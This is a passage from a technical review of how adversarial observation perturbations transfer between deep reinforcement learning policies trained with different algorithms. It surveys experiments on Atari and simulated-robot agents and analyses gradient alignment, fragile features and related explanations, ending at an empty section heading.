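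Noise of the same size had almost no effect, so these are clear cases of transfer to policies trained to resist perturbations. That training seems to have helped more in some games than in others. When Korkmaz computed directions with the elastic-net method and applied them to the same ordinary policy in another episode, the impact was 0.961 in RoadRunner, 0.764 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. If the SA-DDQN test used the same method and perturbation size, switching policies reduced the impact by more than half in RoadRunner and hardly at all in BankHeist. The two policies also came from different training runs, so the new algorithm may not explain the whole reduction.

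Korkmaz concludes that the robust and ordinary policies share "the exact same" sensitive directions, but the table supports a weaker claim, that a direction that harms one policy often harms the other. In RoadRunner, a direction computed in a different game, CrazyClimber, did more damage than one computed in RoadRunner. The test did not include a white-box attack on the SA-DDQN policy, which may have had even more sensitive directions of its own, or the reverse transfer, from SA-DDQN to ordinary double DQN.

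Both policies learn action values in nearly the same way and choose the action with the highest value, so the result is weak evidence about whether perturbations transfer from DQN to an algorithm such as PPO.

### One perturbing network for several algorithms

DDPG, SAC and NAF differ more from one another. All three handle continuous actions and learn action values, but NAF (normalised advantage functions) has no separately trained policy. It gives the action values a simple form whose maximum is easy to find, so it can work much like DQN.

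Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, tested transfer between these algorithms on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Instead of computing each perturbation from a source policy's gradient, they trained a neural network to produce it. The network receives the observation s and outputs values θ(s), and the policy under attack then observes

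s + ε · tanh(θ(s)).

The tanh function keeps every output between −1 and 1, so no reading changes by more than ε. Pan's group trained the network by running a policy on the perturbed observations and giving the network the negative of the policy's rewards. They also trained it to lower the policy's estimate of how good its situation was. Once trained, the network can attack a new policy without further access to the source policy.

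The point of this design is that one network can train against many policies at once. Pan and colleagues varied the policies in five ways:

- 21 versions of the robot with different masses;
- five reward functions;
- five sizes of action space;
- networks with two, three or four layers;
- four algorithms (DDPG, NAF, SAC and PPO).

They then attacked policies with settings held out of training. When the masses, the action space or the network structure varied, a perturbing network trained on many policies did at least as well as one trained without this variety, and it sometimes did better than white-box attacks.

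Transfer was hardest when the reward function differed. In the walking task, each reward function corresponded to a different speed, from 0 (standing still) to 10. Pan and colleagues suggest that attacks suited to one reward may conflict with those suited to another, and they recommend keeping the reward function secret as a defence. But these policies were trained for different tasks, so the results do not show how well a perturbation transfers between two policies with the same goal.

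The test across algorithms was narrower and left out PPO. Pan's group trained three perturbing networks, one each against DDPG, NAF and SAC, and a fourth against all three. They tested every network on all three algorithms at ε = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Transfer was sometimes strong. On HalfCheetah with ε = 0.2, the network trained against SAC harmed the DDPG policy more than the network trained against DDPG did. Pan's group suggests that SAC explores more during training and produces a better policy, which might reveal more of the states where an agent is weak.

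It's also possible that the DDPG-trained network hadn't learned a good attack. A network trained directly against the target could in principle have learned whatever the SAC-trained network did, so its worse performance suggests that its training fell short. The result shows that another algorithm can be a useful source, but not that SAC is generally a better source than DDPG.

Training against all three algorithms did not reliably help. Pan and colleagues say in one place that transfer between algorithms is already strong, which would leave little to gain, and in another that it is "not very stable". Each statement could be true of different pairs of algorithms. The experiment also does not show whether training against several algorithms helps against an unfamiliar one, because they tested the fourth network only on algorithms it had trained against.

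Some of the apparent transfer could be damage that random noise would also have caused, because the perturbations were large and the experiments had no random-noise baseline. In the standard versions of these tasks, an observation consists of 17 measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. With so few inputs, a well-chosen perturbation has only about four times the effect of noise in the linear case.

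### From A2C and ACER to DQN

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer across algorithm families in Atari games and reported scores separately for each target. Their source policies, which they call substitutes, were trained with A2C in Pong and ACER in Chopper Command. ACER is an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside value estimates, and unlike A2C it reuses stored experience. The target policies were trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO.

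Researchers in He's group compared FGSM and several other attacks with their own, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT). FGSM perturbs each frame separately, whereas AAT produces each perturbation from the recent sequence of observations, actions and earlier perturbations, so its changes can build on one another. To train AAT for transfer, they recorded 40,000 episodes in which existing attacks or random noise disturbed the substitute policy.

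Many of those recorded attacks were poor, so AAT also learns which perturbations worked. It estimates the advantage A of each perturbation, a measure of how much better it served the attacker than the state's average. It then shrinks this estimate to

A / (1 + λ|A|),

which always lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. The limit is meant to prevent a wildly optimistic estimate in an unfamiliar state from dominating the attack.

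The table shows the targets' average scores over ten runs. The last two columns are for perturbations generated with the substitute policy.

| Game and source | Target | No attack | FGSM | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | DQN | 19.8 | 18.4 | −18.3 |
| Pong, A2C | A3C | 21.0 | 20.3 | −18.5 |
| Pong, A2C | TRPO | 20.6 | 19.9 | −16.1 |
| Pong, A2C | PPO | 21.0 | 20.3 | −19.0 |
| Chopper Command, ACER | DQN | 3,556 | 2,015 | 569 |
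| Chopper Command, ACER | A3C | 3,864 | 2,212 | 629 |
| Chopper Command, ACER | TRPO | 3,615 | 2,189 | 610 |
| Chopper Command, ACER | PPO | 3,843 | 2,307 | 636 |

With access to the target's weights, FGSM lowered every Pong score to about −20. When transferred from a substitute policy, it did only 2% to 4% as much damage. The figure was 45% to 49% in Chopper Command and 74% to 77% in Breakout, for which the paper does not name the substitute. AAT did 90% to 98% as much damage when transferred as it did with access to the target's weights, against every target in all three games.

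AAT's high percentages in Pong may partly reflect a floor effect, since its white-box attack brought scores close to the minimum of −21. FGSM's white-box attack did too, but its transferred attack had almost no effect.

He and colleagues did not report scores under random noise, but the FGSM results in Pong are a rough substitute. They describe FGSM's perturbations as more visible than AAT's, yet these did little damage to the target policies' scores. The policies were therefore probably not so fragile that any change of AAT's size would have ruined their scores. This reasoning is weaker for Chopper Command and Breakout, where transferred FGSM did considerable damage.

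Five attacks besides AAT also transferred in Pong, lowering the targets' scores to between −6 and −16. Only FGSM and two attacks that perturb selected frames left the scores at 18 or more. The limit on the advantage estimates helped AAT only slightly. Without it, AAT's transferred attack on the A3C policy reduced the score to −17.3 instead of −18.5 in Pong, and to 785 instead of 629 in Chopper Command.

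The results give little sign that perturbations transfer less well between algorithm families than within one. A2C is closely related to A3C but not to DQN, yet perturbations from A2C did similar harm to the A3C and DQN policies. With FGSM, the DQN policy lost 1.4 points and the A3C policy lost 0.7. With AAT, they lost 38.2 and 39.5. If the family mattered most, the A3C policy should have lost much more than the DQN policy.

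However, the substitutes also had different network architectures from all the targets. This may have weakened transfer so much that changing the algorithm made little further difference. Huang's group kept the architecture the same and found that one-step perturbations transferred between algorithms in most games. The different architecture might explain why FGSM failed in Pong here, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

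The results for the other three games, Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, are hard to use because most of the transferred scores in the main comparison are identical to the white-box scores, and a later table in the same paper gives different values.

#### Adding more substitutes

In the classifier experiments of Nasr and colleagues, an attacker who combined several source networks recovered much of the success lost in transfer. In Pong and Qbert, He's group tried something similar with AAT, training it on 40,000 episodes from A2C alone, then on 20,000 each from A2C and ACER, and finally on a mixture from A2C, ACER and ACKTR. The extra substitutes changed AAT's final performance very little, and it took longer to reach a stable level.

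Variety among source policies may still help. In Pong, AAT already brought most targets within three points of the minimum score with A2C alone, which left little room for improvement. The three substitutes were all actor-critic methods, and a DQN policy would have added more variety. Nasr's group looked for changes that raised the average loss across several networks, whereas AAT was trained on a mixture of recordings that each involved one policy.

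#### Simulated robots in both directions

He's group also attacked A3C and D4PG, an extension of DDPG, on five simulated robot tasks. They apparently used each as the substitute for the other, so this is a rare test of transfer in both directions between a policy-gradient method and a method for continuous control. The table gives the targets' scores under AAT.

| Task | D4PG, white-box | D4PG, transferred | A3C, white-box | A3C, transferred |
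|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 25.6 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 40.3 |
| Hopper | 118.6 | 138.3 | 68.7 | 108.5 |
| Humanoid | 5.7 | 28.3 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Pendulum | 36.5 | 78.3 | 30.3 | 68.4 |
| Walker | 60.6 | 128.4 | 20.4 | 108.4 |

The transferred attack was weaker than the white-box attack in all ten comparisons. The gap between the white-box and transferred scores was larger for A3C on three tasks and for D4PG on two, so neither direction was consistently better.

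### When transfer works in only one direction

The largest difference between directions comes from Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020). In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, they moved a simulated robot instead of perturbing its observations. They took a state from an episode in which the robot had stayed safe, shifted it slightly and ran the policy from there. The attack succeeded if the robot later became unsafe, for instance because its body dropped too low. The policy observed the robot's new position correctly throughout.

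The attack used Bayesian optimisation, which needs no access to a policy's weights. It ran the policy from several shifted states, recorded how close the robot came to breaking a safety limit each time, and used a statistical model of those results to choose the next state to try.

For each pair of policies, Xiong and colleagues calculated a "transferable ratio":

(states found against policy A that also defeat policy B) / (all states found against policy A).

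On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the ratios depended heavily on the direction.

| States found against | Share that defeated A2C | Share that defeated PPO |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 100% | 13% |
| PPO | 98% | 100% |
| TRPO | 97% | 23% |

The gap between 98% and 13% looks like a difference between the target policies. The A2C policy failed from nearly every state in the table, whichever policy the state was found against, while the PPO policy survived most of the states found against the other two. In a separate test, random shifts of the same maximum size made the A2C policy fail 1.29% of the time and the PPO policy 0.41%. A difference between algorithm families cannot explain the gap, because A2C, PPO and TRPO are all policy-gradient methods.

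That difference in fragility is much too small to account for a ratio of 98%. Another possibility is that the A2C policy could not cope with the PPO policy's way of moving. The states found against PPO lie close to the PPO policy's own path, and the shifts on Hopper were tiny, at most 0.001 in any measurement. A policy that takes over in the middle of another policy's hop might fall even without a shift. A test that started the A2C policy from the same states without the shifts would have been needed to rule this out.

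Some shared failures may also be purely physical. Xiong's group point out that a robot can have so much forward momentum that no policy could save it. Failures in such states would count as transfer even if the two policies had nothing in common. But such states can't explain all of A2C's failures, because the PPO policy survived 87% of the states where A2C had failed.

On other robots, transfer depended on which policy the states were found against. On Ant, a four-legged robot, more than 78% of the states found against the DDPG policy also defeated each of the others, which were trained with A2C, PPO, SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG). On HalfCheetah, states found against the SAC policy rarely defeated any other policy. Xiong and colleagues used one saved policy for each algorithm on each robot, so these patterns could be specific to individual training runs rather than to the algorithms.

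Some evidence suggests a similar asymmetry in attacks on reinforcement learning more generally. A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a study in which attacks made for DQN also worked on A2C and PPO, while attacks made for A2C had to be applied more often to work on other algorithms. Among the Dreamer agents in *ARB4WM*, how much an attack weakened in transfer also depended mainly on the source. In Hopper, however, the target seemed to matter more.

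If some sources produce perturbations that work on almost any target, an attacker should look for one of those sources, but the choice of source hardly matters for a target that fails under almost any perturbation.

### Identifying the target's algorithm

An attacker may be able to identify the algorithm used to train the target and train their own policy with it, so that the perturbation doesn't have to transfer between algorithms. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) shows that a policy's actions can reveal its training algorithm.

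The 2020 study covered five algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR. For each, the researchers trained 50 successful policies on Cart-Pole and 50 on Pong, and recorded 50 sequences of up to 200 actions from every policy. They then trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from the actions alone. Its accuracy on Cart-Pole averaged 82%, compared with 20% for guessing. DQN was especially easy to recognise, at 95% on Cart-Pole and 100% on Pong, and ACER was the hardest, at 54% on Cart-Pole.

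Sequences were split randomly between training and test data, so the network had probably already seen other sequences from the policies in the test. But it also did well on Cart-Pole policies trained with different settings. Accuracy was 78% to 80% when the learning rate or training length changed, and 72% when the policies had an extra layer.

An attacker who can watch the target play could use such a classifier to choose an algorithm for the source policy. The perturbation would then have to transfer only between training runs, and possibly between network architectures. The method requires training many practice policies, which takes little compute for Cart-Pole but could take a lot for a harder task.

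### Which pairs have been tested?

The following table lists the main tests that altered observations and left the environment alone. It omits Xiong's experiments because they moved the robot.

| Source | Target | Study | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | SA-DDQN | Korkmaz | Impact in three games, with a noise baseline |
| DQN, A3C, TRPO | Each of the other two | Huang and colleagues | Plots that combine the source algorithms |
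| A2C or ACER | DQN, A3C, TRPO, PPO | He and colleagues | Separate scores for each target, without a noise baseline |
| A3C and D4PG | Each other | He and colleagues | Scores on five robot tasks, without a noise baseline |
| DDPG, NAF, SAC | Each of the other two | Pan and colleagues | Plots for two robots, without a noise baseline |

The intrusion detectors described earlier add transfers in both directions between DQN and two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, also without a noise baseline.

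None of the game studies in the table gives a separate score for perturbations transferred from DQN to PPO, A3C or TRPO. The study by He's group measured transfer from actor-critic policies to DQN but did not use DQN as a source. Huang's group did, but their plots combine DQN's perturbations with those from another algorithm.

For robots, the most obvious missing test is of transfer between PPO and SAC, two widely used algorithms. Pan's group trained policies with both but left PPO out of the test across algorithms. Xiong's group included both on Ant and HalfCheetah, but displaced the robots rather than perturbing their observations. The lack of a test between DQN and DDPG matters less, since DQN handles discrete actions and DDPG continuous ones, and they rarely compete for the same task.

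Most of these studies also did not test their perturbations on a second policy trained with the source policy's algorithm, which would help isolate the effect of changing the algorithm. He's group, for instance, could have tested their A2C perturbations on another A2C policy with the target's architecture. Only Huang's group ran such a test.

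## Why does a perturbation transfer at all?

A perturbation transfers when a change that weakens the source policy's preference for an action also weakens the target's. If both networks are roughly linear near the current observation, the effect on the target depends on the angle between the two networks' gradients. It is harder to explain why separately trained networks should have similar gradients. Several explanations come from research on image classifiers, and Korkmaz has adapted one of them to reinforcement learning.

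### How far the target's margin falls

Suppose the target policy scores its preferred action higher than the runner-up by a margin m. The scores may be Q-values or the numbers that a network feeds into its softmax. Let g_T be the gradient of this margin with respect to the observation, and let g_S be the gradient of the source's margin between the same two actions. An attacker who knows only the source moves the observation a distance ε, in the ℓ2 norm, against g_S:

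η = −ε · g_S / ‖g_S‖.

Near the current observation, the target's margin changes by about η · g_T. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, then g_S · g_T = ‖g_S‖ ‖g_T‖ cos θ, and the new margin is

m − ε ‖g_T‖ cos θ.

The target changes its action once ε ‖g_T‖ cos θ exceeds m, so the attacker needs a budget ε of at least m / (‖g_T‖ cos θ). In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same, so cos θ is 1 and the budget is m / ‖g_T‖. Computing the perturbation on a source policy instead multiplies this budget by 1 / cos θ.

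For example, let m = 0.2 and ‖g_T‖ = 2. The last column of the table shows the change to each value when the budget is spread evenly over the 28,224 values of a Pong observation.

| Direction of the perturbation | cos θ | ℓ2 budget needed | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradient | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| Well-aligned source | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0012 |
| Poorly aligned source | 0.05 | 2 | 0.012 |
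| Typical random direction | 0.006 | 16.8 | 0.1 |

A perturbation along a source gradient 60 degrees from the target's needs only twice the white-box budget. A random direction typically has a cosine of 1/√n with the target's gradient, where n is the number of input values, so it needs about 168 times the white-box budget. Half of all random directions would increase the margin. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the √n ratio also holds for non-linear classifiers if their decision boundaries, where the preferred class changes, are flat enough.

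At a cosine of 0.05, a perturbation would be about eight times as effective as typical noise, though an attacker would need 20 times the budget of a white-box attack to have the same effect. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on how often a random direction reaches a given cosine. In 28,224 dimensions, the chance of reaching 0.05 or −0.05 is less than one in a trillion.

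Two policies with that cosine must therefore have something in common, though perhaps not much. If both networks respond only to the same 100 pixels around the ball, cosines of about 0.1 can arise by chance. But such cosines are as likely to be negative as positive, and when the cosine is negative, the perturbation makes the target more confident in its action.

The angle matters in a slightly different way for FGSM, which moves every input by the same amount. Its effect on the target, as a fraction of the white-box effect, is

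Σ sign(g_S,i) · g_T,i / Σ |g_T,i|.

If the two gradients agree in sign on inputs that carry 75% of the target's total gradient and disagree on the rest, the fraction is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An ℓ1 attack changes only the inputs to which the source is most sensitive, so the gradients need to agree only there. Two policies' gradients could disagree over most of the screen, and the policies could still both be vulnerable to a few bright pixels near the ball. This might help explain why ℓ1 perturbations transferred so well in 2017.

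Transfer from one policy to another often differs from transfer in the reverse direction, even though the cosine between their gradients is the same. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) cites this asymmetry as a problem for explanations based only on how similar two models are. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) explains it by differences in gradient size. Suppose policies A and B both have a margin of 0.2, their gradients have lengths 4 and 1, and the cosine is 0.5. A perturbation computed on B then needs a budget of 0.1 to change A's action, while one computed on A needs 0.4 to change B's. At a budget of 0.2, transfer works only from B to A.

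How easily a perturbation fools the target depends on the margin as well as the gradient. The ratio m / ‖g_T‖ estimates the distance to the target's decision boundary. Multiplying all of a DQN's Q-values by ten makes both its gradients and its margins ten times as large, so the ratio stays the same and the DQN is no easier to fool.

### Do gradient angles predict transfer?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same cosine for classifiers. They linearised the target's loss and found that, under an ℓ2 limit, a transferred attack raises the loss cos θ times as much as a white-box attack does. They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the source and target classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. When two classifiers' gradients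 were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar, and the errors caused by transferred attacks were closer to those caused by white-box attacks.

Demontis and colleagues identify two other influences on transfer. One is the target's sensitivity, measured by the size of its input gradient. The other is how much the source's loss at a given input varies when the attacker retrains the source on a new sample of data. If it varies a lot, the attack may have found an input where the loss is high only for that particular source.

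Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, reduced this variability. In the digit experiments, regularised sources produced perturbations that transferred better for every learning algorithm tested, even when the sources were trained on a fifth of the data. An attacker might therefore do better with a smooth source policy than with the one that fits its experience most closely, but these tests covered only classifiers.

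A correlation between gradient alignment and transfer could have a common cause, such as similar training. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained eight pairs of digit classifiers to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. The difference is strong evidence that alignment itself causes transfer.

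Perpendicular gradients are a limited defence, however, because an attacker who has both networks can perturb the input against the average of their gradients. Adam and colleagues show that, in the linear case, this fools either network with a perturbation about twice the usual size.

### Where the linear account breaks down

Under the linear account, a perturbation along a perpendicular direction should have no effect, so the 17% suggests that the account is incomplete. Training may not have made the two gradients perfectly perpendicular on every image. Gradients also change as the input changes, so the attack, which took several steps, could have reached a region where the two were no longer perpendicular.

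More often, extra steps seem to make alignment worse. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) measured the cosine between source and target gradients during iterative attacks on image classifiers and found that the gradients tended to diverge after the first few steps. This fits Inkawhich and colleagues' explanation for the unimpressive results of their iterative attack on Atari agents, although they did not measure the angle between gradients.

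*TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation transfers between two models. The bound rises as the models' loss gradients become more similar, and it is weaker for less smooth models, whose gradients change more quickly between inputs. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a related bound based on the same two properties. Gradient similarity at the original observation is therefore most informative about transfer when the perturbation is small and both networks are smooth.

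Large image classifiers appear to be a counterexample. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found cosines close to zero between the gradients of different models, yet the models' decision boundaries lined up well. Scale may explain part of the conflict. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.0026 with a model's gradient. A cosine of 0.03 would look close to zero in a table, but a perturbation with that cosine would be more than ten times as effective as noise.

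In reinforcement learning, the margin, both gradients and the angle between them change from frame to frame, which the formula doesn't account for. The average cosine between the gradients therefore doesn't show whether they align on the frames that determine the score.

### Shared directions and shared data

The linear account also implies that an attacker rarely depends on one exact direction. With a budget K times the white-box minimum, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 1/K works. Up to K² mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition, or 25 if the budget is five times the minimum. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this result in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* to count how many such directions two digit classifiers share.

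| Networks | Directions that fooled the source | Directions that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 |

These are averages per image. For the fully connected networks, random mixtures of the directions also fooled the target 89% of the time. An attacker could therefore choose from a region of perturbations, much of which fooled both networks. The overlap was much smaller for the convolutional networks, which are more similar to the networks that play Atari games.

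Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of two neural networks, a source and a target. They moved inputs in the direction of a perturbation computed on the source. The inputs crossed the source's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from that point. A perturbation about 20% larger than the minimum needed to cross the source's boundary would therefore often have crossed both.

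This overlap could come from the data. To test that idea, Tramèr's group made a perturbation without any model, by subtracting the average image of one digit from that of another. On 3s and 7s, it lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Any accurate classifier has to respond to the difference between the digits, so a perturbation along that difference can lower the accuracy of models that have little else in common.

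They also built a case where transfer fails. Perturbations initially transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the two had the same sign in 7s and different signs in 3s. The quadratic model could use this pattern because it can multiply two pixels together, but the linear model could not. Both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one no longer worked on the other. Models for the same task can therefore have different weaknesses if they rely on different patterns.

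### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer a broader version of the data-based explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on normal data, though a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong label.

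Training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, including features people cannot see. Two classifiers trained on similar data may well learn the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will then mislead both.

To test whether such features are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Random guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have contained information about the real classes.

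To connect this result to transfer, they trained networks with five architectures on a similarly mislabelled dataset. The original network's perturbations transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from this dataset. Five architectures are a small sample, and some may simply have resembled the original network more closely. But the finding fits the idea that perturbations transfer between networks that use the same fragile features.

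Atari games may have many such features. Inkawhich and colleagues noted that the frames have no grain or changes in lighting. A faint brightness difference that these would hide in a photograph could therefore be a reliable clue in a game, and ordinary training would not discourage a policy from using it.

### Features or quirks of the weights?

Later work questions how much of the problem these features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use features in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that some perturbations do not use predictive features.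 Perturbations that exploit a blind spot would probably transfer poorly, so a white-box attack could find both kinds while only the feature-based ones transferred to another network.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) proposes that adversarial perturbations work because a network's features overlap. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions only if some of their directions overlap. Changing one feature then also changes the values the network computes for the features that overlap with it. An attacker can combine many of these small side effects to push the network towards a wrong answer.

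In the simplest experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, a small network had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in its input. The network first passed the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. They varied how the inputs were correlated and tested whether perturbations transferred between networks trained from different seeds.

| Correlation in the training data | Transfer rate |
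|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes active together, in a ring | 98% |

Without correlations, each network could arrange the class directions in its own way, and a perturbation that exploited one arrangement usually failed on another. Strong correlations made every network arrange them in nearly the same way. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

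The experiment shows that changing only the structure of the training data can move transfer from almost none to almost complete. It does not show that this mechanism operates in game-playing policies, and Stevinson's group say that the mechanism is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In the Atari network from 2017, the last hidden layer has 256 units and the output covers at most 18 actions, so nothing forces features to overlap in that layer. Features could still overlap in earlier layers, or in the last hidden layer if training left most of its units redundant.

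A perturbation may transfer between policies even if their internal features differ. Gupta and colleagues point out that if two networks compute the same function, a change to the input has the same effect on both outputs, even if their internal representations differ. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Input perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the attacker had not used. But perturbations added to a hidden layer mostly failed to transfer.

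### Korkmaz's argument about the environment

Korkmaz applies fragile features to reinforcement learning and concludes that these features belong to the training environment, not to a particular policy. The main evidence is that a perturbation direction computed in a single state can harm an agent throughout another episode, and sometimes even an agent playing a different game. The table shows the impact of directions computed in the same game and in another game, using the elastic-net and Carlini–Wagner methods.

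| Game played | Same game, elastic-net | Same game, Carlini–Wagner | Other game, elastic-net | Other game, Carlini–Wagner | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.496 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| James Bond | 0.612 | 0.019 | 0.910 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.517 | 0.228 | 0.312 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
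| Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

Korkmaz also recorded which actions the agents took because of the perturbation. If a direction corresponds to a feature that the policy associates with one action, it should push the agent towards that action in many states. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action. The share was 38% in BankHeist, 35% in James Bond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% of the changes went to the two actions that move the player directly left, compared with about 11% if the changes were spread evenly over the game's 18 actions.

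The 71% is weaker evidence than it looks. Korkmaz notes that the perturbed CrazyClimber agent got stuck in one state, where almost any other action would have freed it. An agent that keeps seeing nearly the same frame will keep making nearly the same mistake, and each one counts towards the total. Most of the changes in that game also replaced one particular action with another. James Bond provides stronger evidence despite its lower percentage, because the direction turned many different intended actions into the same one.

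A perturbation that consistently pushes a policy towards one action doesn't show that the weakness comes from the environment. In the linear policies of Korkmaz's proof, shifting the observation along one action's weights favours that action, whatever the policy learned from the game. If the weakness does come from the environment, the perturbation should also affect other policies trained there. The transfer to SA-DDQN policies described earlier is more direct evidence for this explanation, though SA-DDQN and the source policy's algorithm are both versions of double DQN.

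### Does the crafting method matter?

The results across games depend heavily on how Korkmaz computed the direction. In CrazyClimber, a direction from another game had an impact of 0.993 with the elastic-net method but only 0.036, no more than noise, with Carlini–Wagner. Carlini–Wagner was strong enough to do harm in that game, since a direction it found in CrazyClimber itself had an impact of 0.956. Elastic-net directions from another game clearly did more harm than noise in all six cases, but Carlini–Wagner directions did so in only three.

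Elastic-net perturbations change fewer pixels by larger amounts, so they may introduce visible specks that distract an agent in any game. As with the 2017 ℓ1 attacks, ruling this out would require a control with the same sparse form, such as the same perturbation with its pixel positions shuffled. If the shuffled version did as much harm, the original perturbation could transfer without its direction corresponding to any feature the policies share.

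### Fragility to any structured change

Korkmaz's later work gives another reason for caution. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered Atari observations in ways that required no information about the policy. The table compares the impacts of these changes with that of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Change to the observation | BankHeist | James Bond | Pong |
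|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner perturbation | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.995 |
| Shift of one or two pixels | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Rotation by 1.4 to 3 degrees | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.990 |
| Slight blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.000 |

An agent that fails when the picture moves by a pixel may fail under many fixed patterns, including one computed in a different game. That would also explain why, in half of the games in the 2022 experiments, a direction from another game did at least as much harm as one from the same game. If each direction exploited a feature useful for playing the game it came from, the direction from the same game would normally do more harm.

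The comparison is inexact because Korkmaz matched these changes to the attacks by how similar the images look, not by ℓ2 norm. Shifting an image by one pixel can greatly change the pixel values along every edge, whereas the 2022 directions were small enough that noise of the same size did almost nothing. General fragility is therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation for the results across games.

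Reversing the sign of a direction would help to distinguish the two explanations. Under the linear account, if adding v makes the preferred action less likely, subtracting v should make it more likely. If both v and −v sharply lower the score, the agent is probably reacting to an unfamiliar pattern. The test is not conclusive, because −v could also lower the score under the linear account by favouring some other wrong action.

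### How consistent are a policy's sensitive directions?

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) measured how well a policy's sensitive directions agree between episodes. The method computes the loss gradient in every state visited over ten episodes, then finds the single direction that best captures those gradients. It then measures how well that direction captures the gradients from another set of episodes, as a fraction of what the best direction for that set would achieve. A value of 1 means that the direction from the first set does as well as the second set's own best direction.

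For unperturbed play by the same policy, the value was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. In Pong, the most sensitive direction therefore varied considerably even between two sets of games played by one policy. A single fixed direction still did the most damage in Pong, so a perturbation evidently does not have to follow a policy's most sensitive direction to ruin its score.

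The linear account may also resolve a conflict between two of Korkmaz's papers. The 2022 paper concludes that ordinary policies and policies trained for robustness share the same sensitive directions, while the 2024 paper reports that robust training produces "disjoint" ones. Under the linear account, a perturbation whose direction has a cosine of only 0.2 with the target's gradient still works at five times the white-box budget, so two policies can have quite different most-sensitive directions and still fail under the same perturbation.

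## Why is transfer weaker across algorithm families?

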